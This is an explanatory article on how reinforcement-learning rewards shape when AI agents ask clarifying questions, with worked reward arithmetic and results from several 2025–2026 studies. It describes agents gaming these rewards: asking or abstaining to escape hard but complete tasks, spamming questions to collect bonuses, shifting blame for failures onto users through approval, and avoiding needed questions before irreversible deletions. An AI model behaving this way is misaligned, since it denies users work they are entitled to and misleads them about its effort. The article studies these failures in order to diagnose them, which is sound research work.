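# How Rewards for Asking Distort the Questions AI Agents Ask

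## How asking becomes part of an agent's reward

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or filling in forms. It can also ask its user for a missing fact, a choice between two readings of the request, or permission to do something irreversible. People leave a lot unsaid when they give instructions, so an agent that never asks will sometimes confidently do the wrong task, while one that asks about everything saves its user little work. One way to teach the balance is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. If asking raises or lowers the reward, by design or by accident, training changes how often the agent asks and what kinds of questions it asks.

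### Training by reward

A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text, or token, a probability and then drawing one. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. An agent's possible actions include answering, using a tool and asking. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy, so two rollouts of the same task can differ. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained assistants on queries such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's team or the women's. The assistant might ask which team in one rollout and answer for the men in another.

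The *outcome reward* is the part of the reward that depends only on the result, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. It doesn't score questions directly, but it still affects whether an agent asks, because an agent that obtains a missing fact succeeds more often. It also gives full reward to a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues, who trained their assistant to imitate its own best rollouts, recognized that the top-scoring rollout might contain a poor choice that happened to work. They therefore looked for the sequence of actions that scored best on average across all the interpretations of a query.

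Many experiments on asking use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The method samples several rollouts of the same task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used GRPO on a game in which a shopping assistant must work out which item a customer means. Each group had four rollouts, and the reward was 1 for the right item or −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question. Suppose one rollout guesses right (1.0), one guesses wrong (−1.0), and two ask a question and then choose correctly (0.9 each). The average is 0.45, so before division by the standard deviation, the right guess scores 0.55, each rollout that asked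 scores 0.45, and the wrong guess scores −1.45. Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess most in this group. The disadvantage of guessing shows only over many groups, because an even guess between two items earns 0 on average.

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same credit, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same rollout are reinforced or discouraged together. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Once a policy always asks or never asks, the group contains no rollout of the other kind for comparison, which is partly why asking rates can drift to an extreme and stay there.

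Training takes thousands of rollouts, so a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person, usually answers the agent's questions. Berant and colleagues gave theirs the intended reading of the query and told it to answer questions without revealing that reading. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used a single model both to grade the assistant's answers and to write the user's replies.

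In open-ended chat, there is often no test that can check a response, so developers use a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score responses during training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a typical method. Annotators wrote prompts and chose the better of two responses to each. The reward model learned the pattern in their choices from more than a million of these comparisons, and could then score new responses without them.

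### Four ways for asking to enter the reward

Developers who want fewer confident errors often give *safe credit*, a fixed score for asking or declining that is higher than the score for a wrong answer. It usually rewards *abstention*, which means ending a task without an answer, for instance with "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of a GRPO group of two responses, one an abstention and one a fabrication. If both earn −1, both equal the group average and training favours neither. If the abstention earns 0 and the fabrication −1, training reinforces the abstention. For questions that have no answer, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the model 0.3 for an explicit "I don't know" and a further 0.7 if it correctly names what is missing. The same reward penalises refusing a solvable problem, which suggests that its designers expected the credit to encourage refusals there too.

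An *ask bonus* rewards the question itself, whatever the outcome of the task. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several pieces of critical information in each of a set of coding and database tasks. They then trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for every question that hit one of these gaps and −0.1 for every question that missed or was a repeat. At the end they added the share of the gaps that the model had found. This reward doesn't depend on whether the code works. That matters less in their tasks than it might elsewhere, because they designed the tasks so that no agent could pass without closing every gap. On held-out tasks, both the quality of the questions and the pass rate rose. The held-out set was small, though, with 30 tasks in each domain, and in ordinary work some gaps may not matter.

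Other bonuses reward particular features of a question. Zhao and colleagues removed details from queries, then gave 0.8 for a question that covered some of the missing details and 1.0 for one that covered all of them. They subtracted 0.8 for a question that covered none and 2.0 for an answer before the last turn. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which concerns questions about images, includes a bonus for wording that follows clarification-style patterns and contains keywords for the type of ambiguity. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases its bonus on how much the user's reply helps a second model, frozen during training, predict the correct answer.

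An *ask cost* is a penalty for each question an agent asks. Berant and colleagues score a conversation by the accuracy of the final answer, minus α for each clarifying question and β for each word of the answer. Asking therefore scores higher than answering directly when a question can raise expected accuracy by more than α. Because the right penalties depend on the user and the setting, they put α and β in the assistant's prompt and varied them during training. The trained policy also adjusted to values not used in training.

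Human preference scores can reward or punish asking even when no part of the reward refers to it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary rating suppresses questions. A rater who sees only the next reply must compare a complete answer with a question that doesn't yet provide one, and may choose the answer even though it presumes too much. They did not measure this bias, but they tested a remedy. They continued the conversation for one more exchange with simulated users and based the preference on how it turned out. Models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher on a standard measure of overlap with the answers that different users expected than models trained on labels for single replies.

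### What a question is worth and what the reward pays

Let p0 be the agent's chance of success if it proceeds without asking, p1 its chance once it has the answer, and k the burden on the person asked. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Then

value of the question = p1 − p0 − k

The idea comes from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states it more generally. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus both the expected utility of the best action now and a penalty for the burden on the user. In the simple form, where success is worth 1 and the penalty is k = 0.05, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. This threshold falls as the stakes rise. In the paper's experiments, a correct guess in an animal guessing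 game is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05, a question that raises the chance of success by three percentage points therefore has a net value of −0.02 in the game and 0.25 in the diagnosis.

A question can be informative and still have no value. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals a preference but leaves p1 equal to p0, whereas asking about an arrival deadline can settle the choice. They also stress that a question's value depends on the agent's policy at the time. An agent that ignores the reply gains nothing, an agent that misuses it does worse than if it had not asked, and training shifts p0 and p1 by different amounts. They therefore estimate the value from paired rollouts, with and without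 the question.

Now add an ask bonus a and an ask cost c. Asking changes the agent's expected reward by

what the reward pays = p1 − p0 + a − c

The gain in success, p1 − p0, is the same in both expressions. The person's burden k appears only in the value, while a and c appear only in the reward. The reward and the value agree when c − a equals k. Otherwise, the reward gives the wrong incentive for a range of questions.

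*Over-asking* means asking when the value of the question is negative. The reward favours it when a − c exceeds −k, because a question whose benefit is too small to cover the burden can then still pay. *Help avoidance* means not asking when the value is positive, and the reward favours it when c − a exceeds k. Some worked cases, all with k = 0.05:

| p0 | p1 | a | c | Value of the question | What the reward pays | Result |
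|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | asks, and should |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 | over-asking |
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.02 | over-asking |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.10 | help avoidance |

In the second row, the answer makes no difference to the task, but the agent still earns 0.15 for asking. The third row has neither a bonus nor a cost, and the reward still slightly favors the wrong choice. A pure outcome reward doesn't count the person's time, so the agent gains by asking any question that helps at all. Some ask cost is therefore right in principle, but the one in the last row is the wrong size.

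Rewards from different papers have to be put on the same scale before they can be compared. Khebour and Krishnaswamy subtract 0.1 per question, but they give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a gain in accuracy counts twice as much as it would on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, their penalty is 0.05. With two candidate items and a question that separates them, asking raises the chance of a right answer from p0 = 0.5 to p1 = 1, a net gain of 0.45 after the penalty.

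The other two routes fit the same expression with small changes. A reward model that scores questions below direct answers acts like an unintended penalty for asking, and one that scores them higher acts like a bonus. Where safe credit ends the rollout, the agent never receives an answer, so the fixed score replaces p1 and the agent compares it with p0.

### Needed questions, asked and unasked

To tell whether an agent asks needless questions or misses needed ones, we have to know which questions its tasks called for. *Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that were needed. *Question recall* is the share of the needed questions that the agent asked. Trinh and colleagues can compute both because they know every gap they put into a task. In their example, an agent asks fifty questions about a task with five gaps and closes four of them, so its recall is 80% and its precision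 8%. Their single score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%, so asking many needless questions lowers the score. Both measures are needed because models can err in either direction. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had higher precision than Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.3% against 35.6%) but much lower recall (14.0% against 59.2%). Newer models have since replaced both.

The number of questions an agent asks can be a very misleading measure. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, the untrained model asked something in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else, and it earned less than a version that never asked. Asking more questions also does not necessarily improve results. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to clarify software tasks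 asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and had comparable success.

Four distortions recur when the reward and the value of a question come apart:

- Over-asking: a coding agent stops to have its user choose between two libraries that would serve equally well.
- Formulaic questions: the agent opens with "Could you tell me more?" whatever the request. The designers of *InfoPO* (2026) worried that a reward for information might pay for exactly this, since such openers draw long replies.
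- Redundant questions, whose answer is already in the agent's context or within its easy reach: a support agent asks for the order number that the customer typed in the first message.
- Help avoidance: an agent told to delete the old records picks the cut-off date itself, because in training each question lost it points.

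## Safe credit and the question as an escape from hard tasks

If a question earns a fixed score and ends the task, its value to the agent is the same on every task, while the value of an attempt falls as tasks get harder. When the chance of success is low enough, the agent therefore scores higher on average by asking than by trying, even if the user's request is complete. For example, a coding agent that is likely to fail a difficult refactoring can ask which module to start with, collect the safe credit and stop. The question looks careful to the user, but it benefits the agent only by letting it avoid the attempt.

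### Where the line falls

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L, and asking earns a. With a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That beats a only if

p > (a + L)/(1 + L)

The idea predates language models. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify. Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the risk of error exceeds the loss from rejecting, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error. Here the risk of error is 1 − p. Asking scores 1 − a less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L less, so the threshold for the risk is (1 − a)/(1 + L). With no safe credit (a = 0), the agent should ask when p is below L/(1 + L), so the penalty for errors alone determines how cautious it should be.

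Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build a grading scheme on this case. They would add a confidence target t to the instructions of each test question and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the model's confidence exceeds t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

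Safe credit raises the line further. The table is for a hypothetical agent whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across its tasks, so it would get half of them right if it always answered. With the line at T, it loses a fraction T² of those right answers and avoids a fraction 2T − T² of the wrong ones.

| Penalty L | Credit a | Answer only if p exceeds | Right answers forgone | Wrong answers avoided |
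|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 42% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 56% | 94% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 56% | 94% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 81% | 99% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 86% | 99.5% |

With a penalty of 1, a credit of 0.5 has the same effect as tripling the penalty and paying no credit. A developer who adds a modest credit to an existing penalty has therefore made the effective penalty for errors much larger, perhaps without meaning to. The tradeoff between losing right answers and avoiding wrong ones also gets worse as the confidence threshold for answering rises. When the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.75, the agent loses another 31% of its right answers and avoids only another 19% of its wrong ones.

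The formula contains only the chance of success, so the credit is the same whether that chance is low because the user left something out or because the work is hard. Some refinements strengthen the incentive to escape hard tasks. *TIAR* (2026) objects that the scores in *TruthRL* (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for an error) fix the break-even point at a 0.5 chance of success, however difficult the questions are. Its own abstention reward is 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. These values fit the formula 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, while an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average. If the abstention reward follows 1 − 2p throughout, the break-even point stays at 0.5 and the incentive on either side of it doubles. An agent that fails every attempt at a fully specified but hard task then gets the maximum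 reward for declining it.

*TruthRL* also tests a variant that gives 1 for expressing uncertainty on questions judged to be beyond the model's knowledge and −1 for any other response, which would include a correct answer. If the questions are not relabeled during training, a model that learns an answer loses a point for giving it. The simple version generally worked better.

### Solvable tasks lost to the credit

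Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the credit directly. They used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The results, in percentages of questions, were:

| Credit a | Line | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
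|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Granite stopped answering any questions, although it got about half of them right when abstaining wasn't rewarded. With a credit of 0.3 for abstaining, a model that always says "I don't know" earns 0.30 per question, while the Granite run that answered everything would earn −0.02.

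Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the larger one's better sense of its own uncertainty. This fits the arithmetic, because a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has roughly the same p on every question, so it crosses the threshold on all of them at about the same time. But the test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

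An agent also has to use the exit sometimes before training can reinforce it. On open-ended maths problems, the untrained Granite almost never said "I don't know". After training with a credit of −0.25, it never did, and it got 66.0% right. Jha and colleagues then first used supervised examples to teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. With the same credit, it now abstained on 81.2% of problems and got 8.6% right. The supervised step caused some of the drop in accuracy, since the model got only 25.2% right even when a credit of −0.95 kept abstention down to 5.4%. Still, when an agent already asks often, safe credit has much more asking to reinforce.

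GRPO adds to the push toward abstention on hard tasks, where a group often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) points out that in such a group, any credit above the wrong-answer score favors abstention. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, for example, the abstention's normalized score is about 1.7 whether the credit is 0.3 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

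This can shift the success rate below which training favours abstaining. With a credit of −0.25, an agent with a 40% chance of success should answer, since an attempt is worth −0.2. But averaged over all possible groups of three attempts and one abstention, the abstention still scores about 0.15. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards have little spread, so dividing by that spread magnifies the abstention's advantage. *KARL* describes early abstention that can become irreversible, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how answering collapses under such rewards.

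Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, looked at which questions a model refuses after training with the *TruthRL* reward. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, the model had answered 84.29% of the refused questions incorrectly before this training. A confidence check outside the model, which samples several answers and measures whether they agree in meaning, did about equally well (84.64%). The trained model had a lower error rate for the same number of answers mainly because its answers had improved.

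They therefore recommend training for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold. With a small classifier on the model's internal activations as the confidence check, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below *TruthRL*'s at the same answer rate, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

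When Zhang and colleagues retrained with different abstention credits, the answer rate barely changed, whereas in Jha and colleagues' experiment, Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. Different models and tasks may explain the contrast, but neither result suggests that the credit reliably controls how often a model answers. A developer can also move an external threshold after training.

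### A fixed reward for stopping

A threshold outside the model shows the effect of a fixed credit more clearly, because the model doesn't change. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abandon a maths problem partway through its reasoning. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping earns a fixed r. With no penalty for errors, the formula reduces to p > r, so the model should stop as soon as its chance of success falls below r. A small network estimates that chance from the model's internal activations after each token.

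The stopping rate is the share of attempts in which the estimate falls below r at some point. It rises with r and with the difficulty of the problems. Phi-3, one of the models tested, gets 87% of grade-school maths problems right but only 16% of olympiad problems, so the same r would stop few of its grade-school attempts and many of its olympiad attempts. In the experiments, Davidov and colleagues chose a stopping rate and then found the value of r that gave that rate on held-out problems. The actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

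When Phi-3 stopped on 90% of olympiad problems, 64% of its finished answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. A Qwen model reached 91%, compared with 75%. Finished answers became much more reliable, but the models solved fewer problems. Out of 100 olympiad problems, Phi-3 solves 16 if it always finishes and about 6 if it stops on 90 of them. Qwen goes from 43 to about 9. With a reward of r = 0.5 for stopping, Phi-3's average reward would still rise from 0.16 to 0.51. A better estimator couldn't recover many of the lost solutions, because the model would still finish only 10 of the 100 problems.

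Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens after the model stops. Davidov and colleagues define r as the value of the fallback, such as handing the problem to an expert or a stronger model. If the expert's solution is worth 0.5 after subtracting the value of the expert's time, the model is right to stop whenever its chance of solving the problem is below 0.5. If nobody takes over, the model gets credit for a solution that doesn't exist. Davidov and colleagues also note that a single value for r has limits, since a nearly solved problem can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

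### Questions that end the task and questions that return an answer

Asking can also bring back a reply, after which the agent has to do the work. The reward for asking then depends on p1, the chance of success with the reply, and the escape mostly closes. The following cases use a penalty of 1 for errors, a credit of 0.3 for a question that ends the task, and an ask cost of 0.1 for a question that doesn't:

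| Task | p0 | p1 | Proceed | Ask and stop | Ask and continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, nothing missing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hard, nothing missing | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| A detail missing | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

When asking ends the task, the agent gains more by asking on the hard task (0.90) than on the one with a missing detail (0.30). If the task continues after the question, the agent gains only by asking about the missing detail. But if the simulated user is willing to solve the problem, asking again lets the agent escape hard tasks, because p1 then rises on those tasks too.

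He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, use a hybrid. They train a household robot to decide whether to ask a person about their intentions before helping. A question returns the true intention and the robot carries on, but the reward depends only on whether the question was needed. Rightly skipping a question earns 1, asking a needed one earns 1 − c, wrongly skipping one earns −1, and asking a needless one earns −c. Let q be the chance that the question is needed. Skipping earns (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Asking earns q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c, or q − c. Asking therefore pays once

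q > (1 + c)/3

He et al. do not assign a value to c, the penalty for asking. At c = 0.1, a question must be needed more than 37% of the time to be worth asking, and at c = 0.5, more than 50%. Even with no penalty, it must be needed more than a third of the time.

A plain outcome reward, with 1 for success and −1 for failure, gives a very different threshold. If the reply always puts the robot right, asking is the better choice once q exceeds c/2, which is 0.05 at c = 0.1. The thresholds differ because *PACT* gives a needless question −c, as though the robot had achieved nothing, although it goes on to help correctly. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of misreading the person, and c = 0.1 matches the burden of a question. Under the outcome reward, skipping the question earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.9. Under the *PACT* reward, skipping still earns 0.6 but asking earns only 0.1, so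 this reward tends to encourage help avoidance.

The experiments simulated people with fixed personalities and routines in five homes, over several days of twelve hourly steps each. The robot could ask at two points, once about the person's intention and once about the specific task. He and colleagues report the results mainly as curves. Versions that could ask generally inferred intentions and tasks better than versions that couldn't. The robot trained with this reward asked often at first, then less as it built up a history with the person. It had strong accuracy and asked less than a version prompted with examples, which asked most often.

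The reward may not fully explain that restraint. A daily budget also limited the number of questions, and the robot's prompt included the remaining budget. A second trained version performed similarly with a simpler objective, which had one penalty for each question and another for each error made without asking. Under that objective, asking breaks even when the probability of error equals the ratio of the question penalty to the error penalty, as in Chow's rule.

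*PACT* counts a question as needed if the robot would otherwise have got the person's wishes wrong. That works in a home where the person knows the answer to everything the robot is unsure about, but it would be risky for a coding agent. If a question is needed whenever the agent would have failed without asking, then every hard task calls for one, and the agent earns 1 − c for asking about a bug that the user can't explain either.

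### When the reply shifts the blame

A question that lets work continue can still be an escape if the reply shifts responsibility for the result. Suppose an agent asks whether it may drop an old database index to speed up a migration. The user doesn't know what the index does and says yes, and a report stops working. A grader who reads the conversation may judge that the agent did what the user approved. Asking didn't make the agent more likely to succeed, but it moved responsibility for the failure to the user.

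Approval might change the reward for a wrong result from −L to 0. The agent then gains (1 − p)L by asking, minus any penalty for asking. With L = 1 and a 40% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.2 without approval and 0.4 with it. If the grader counts every approved result as correct, the expected reward with approval is 1. In both cases, as with safe credit, the agent gains most on the tasks it is most likely to get wrong.

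Some replies change what counts as a good result. The user may have to choose between speed and cost, or decide whether to accept the risk of an irreversible step. Offloading is different because the user adds no relevant knowledge or preference and approves a plan they can't assess.

*PACT* has part of this structure, because a needed question earns 1 − c whatever the robot does with the reply. But its simulated people always give the true answer, so they can't approve a mistake. Jha, Zhang, Davidov and their colleagues didn't include a person in their experiments, so those experiments don't test offloading, which remains a prediction from the arithmetic. A simulated user that answers "go ahead" to everything would test it directly. Those replies contain no information, so an agent that still earns more by asking must be gaining from the approval. Grading the result against a goal fixed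 before the conversation would remove that gain.

### Safe credit against confident guessing

The obvious defence of safe credit is that the alternative is worse. Kalai and colleagues show that if wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, a model scores best by never abstaining, however unsure it is. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, which also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

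Jha and colleagues' results support this defence up to a point. When the credit rose from −0.5 to 0.3, Qwen's right answers fell by 12.6 points and its wrong answers by 29.0. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the higher credit is better whenever an error does more than 0.43 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Most medical or legal uses would easily meet that condition. The result is less favourable when compared with the untrained model given the "I don't know" option, since right answers fell by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.0.

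But this only justifies credit for admitting ignorance. A user who is told "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a user who is asked a question expects their reply to help, and may spend ten minutes writing one for an agent that was never going to finish the task. The agent therefore needs a separate way to say that it can't do the work, and any safe credit should go to that. If a question earns the same credit, the agent has no reason to admit that it can't do the task instead of asking.

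The credit could also vary with the decision. In Sawarni and colleagues' setting, a policy chooses between two treatments, and abstaining earns the value of a random choice plus a small bonus. Suppose the treatments succeed 5% and 25% of the time and the bonus is 0.05. Abstaining earns 0.20 and choosing the better treatment earns 0.25, so the policy chooses, even though either treatment would probably fail. With a fixed credit of 0.3, it would abstain. Tying the credit to the value of a random choice removes the reward for avoiding difficulty, but it still rewards needless questions, because abstaining earns the bonus even when both treatments are equally good.

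### Questions that follow difficulty

An agent that asks for information should ask more when something is missing, while one that asks to escape should ask more when the task is hard. In ordinary task sets, long and difficult requests also tend to leave more out. To separate the two effects, developers need tasks the agent finds easy and tasks it finds hard, each in a complete version and a version with a necessary detail removed. They can measure difficulty by turning off the option to ask and counting how often the agent succeeds on the complete version. If the asking rate on complete tasks rises during training, mostly on the hard ones, the agent is using questions to avoid difficult work.

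The formula also predicts that, with a penalty of 1 and a credit of 0.3, questions on complete tasks will become common where the success rate falls below about 0.65. Changing the credit should move that point, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it may move very little in practice.

Deliberately removing details matters because people can't reliably judge what is missing. In an experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), participants judged whether questions were answerable. They recognised answerable maths problems more accurately than unanswerable ones, but there was no clear difference for common-sense questions.

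Models can also treat a hard problem as if it were missing information. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates abstentions that claim a maths problem is unanswerable from all other abstentions. Before the training described in the paper, Qwen 3 4B called 1.6% of easy problems, 2.1% of medium ones and 3.3% of hard ones unanswerable. Its rate of other abstentions stayed between 0.6% and 0.8%. These rates are low, and some hard problems may really be flawed, but safe credit could reinforce a tendency to call hard problems unanswerable.

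Overall scores can hide a model's shift towards attempting fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model gets only 0.05% of all questions wrong, against 8% for the other, but it also gets only 4.95% right, against 72%. A developer who tracks only errors would see a move towards the cautious model as steady progress. Plotting the share of tasks attempted beside the error rate on those attempts shows whether the model is making fewer errors while attempting fewer tasks.

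The check has to run early in training, while the rate of asking or abstaining still varies with difficulty. In the confidence-calibration experiments, two of the rewards drove abstention above 97% on easy, medium and hard problems alike, which erased the pattern that would have identified the cause.

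## Bonuses that produce question spam and vague questions

Safe credit rewards an agent once, for a question that ends the task. An ask bonus rewards a question and lets the task continue, so the agent can collect it again on the next turn. Suppose the bonus exceeds the ask cost by 0.1 and a task allows 16 turns. The first question may raise the chance of success, but each further question adds 0.1 even after the user has supplied the missing detail. An agent that asks 15 questions and then succeeds gets a total reward of 2.5, while one that succeeds straight away gets 1. If the bonus doesn't depend on what the question is about, it also gives the agent no reason to work out what it needs to know. "Could you tell me more?" gets the same bonus as a question about the one missing date, and so does a repeated question.

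Developers therefore attach conditions to the bonus. For example, the question may have to address a known gap, or the reply may have to change what the agent does next. These conditions remove the crudest spam but can still reward questions that a user would rather not answer.

### A benchmark with planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues, whose reward for hitting gaps was described earlier, trained their agent on tasks from HiL-Bench, a benchmark of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing a necessary value, making a requirement ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database request asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could guess or look up, such as a port number with a common default. A task entered the benchmark only if reference models passed it at most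 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when told how to resolve every gap.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", including when a broad question touches the topic without isolating a gap. Measured against human labels, these decisions had 97% precision and 91% recall, so the tool rejects roughly one good question in eleven.

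The benchmark's Ask-F1 score, which fell to 14.5% for the agent with fifty questions, is the harmonic mean of question precision and recall. The pass rate does not penalise needless questions, and it can rank models differently. On database tasks, GLM-5.1 closed 55% of the gaps with 21% precision and passed 33% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 closed 52% with 69% precision and passed 27%. At about four gaps per task, GLM-5.1 asked roughly ten questions per task and GPT-5.5 roughly three. A reward for passing alone would favour GLM-5.1, although it asked about three times as many questions.

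No model did well overall. Given the missing facts in advance, the four models in the main experiment passed 86–91% of database tasks and 67–85% of software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for those facts, they passed 5–39% of database tasks and 1–9% of software tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best combined result on the full leaderboard, 29%, with precision and recall both at 53%.

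### What the per-question reward pays for

The reward that Trinh and colleagues used to train Qwen3 32B pays 0.3 for a hit and −0.1 for a miss or a repeat. If π is the chance that a question hits, asking it earns 0.3π − 0.1(1 − π) on average. That is positive when

π > 0.25

The agent therefore gains from questions that are nearly three times as likely to miss as to hit. The terminal reward, which is the share of gaps found, lowers the threshold further. With n gaps, each new hit brings another 1/n, and the condition becomes

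π > 0.1 / (0.4 + 1/n)

The agent breaks even if 17% of its questions close a gap on a task with five gaps, or 14% on a task with three. With five gaps, it can waste five questions for every gap it closes. Trinh and colleagues also set the terminal reward to zero when the agent finds no gaps, to discourage it from never asking. This rule has no effect, because the share of gaps found is already zero then.

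The reward does stop the most extreme spam. An agent can earn the bonus for each gap only once, so after finding them all it loses 0.1 for every further question. The agent that asks fifty questions and gets four hits would gain 1.2 for the hits, lose 4.6 for the misses and gain 0.8 at the end, for a total of −2.6.

Moderate spam can still earn a higher reward. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks 3 questions and hits 2 gaps earns 1.0, and its Ask-F1 is 57%. An agent that asks 12 questions and hits all 4 gaps earns 1.4, although its Ask-F1 is only 50%. Whether the nine extra questions are worth asking depends on the task. In HiL-Bench, the first agent fails because missing any gap causes failure. If passing is worth 1 and each question's burden on the user subtracts 0.05, the second agent's work is worth 0.4 and the first agent's −0.15. In ordinary work, the last two gaps might be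 details that the user would leave to the agent. The first agent would then succeed too, and its work would be worth 0.85, but the second agent would still earn the higher reward.

The last column below is a rough estimate of what three frontier models would have earned under this reward. It is calculated from the published question counts, precision and recall, and assumes that no model asked about the same gap twice.

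| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Passed | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 0.26 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 35.3% | 0.87 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 39.3% | 1.14 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% | 2.0% | 0.42 |
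| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% | 5.3% | 0.61 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 0.37 |

On database tasks, the reward ranks the models in the same order as their pass rates. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks but would have received the least reward. The ranking by passes is uncertain because Claude passed only about 14 of 150 tasks, but a reward that leaves out the result couldn't reflect the difference anyway. Nearly three in four of Claude's software questions missed, yet its questions would still have produced a net reward of about 0.02 per task before the terminal reward.

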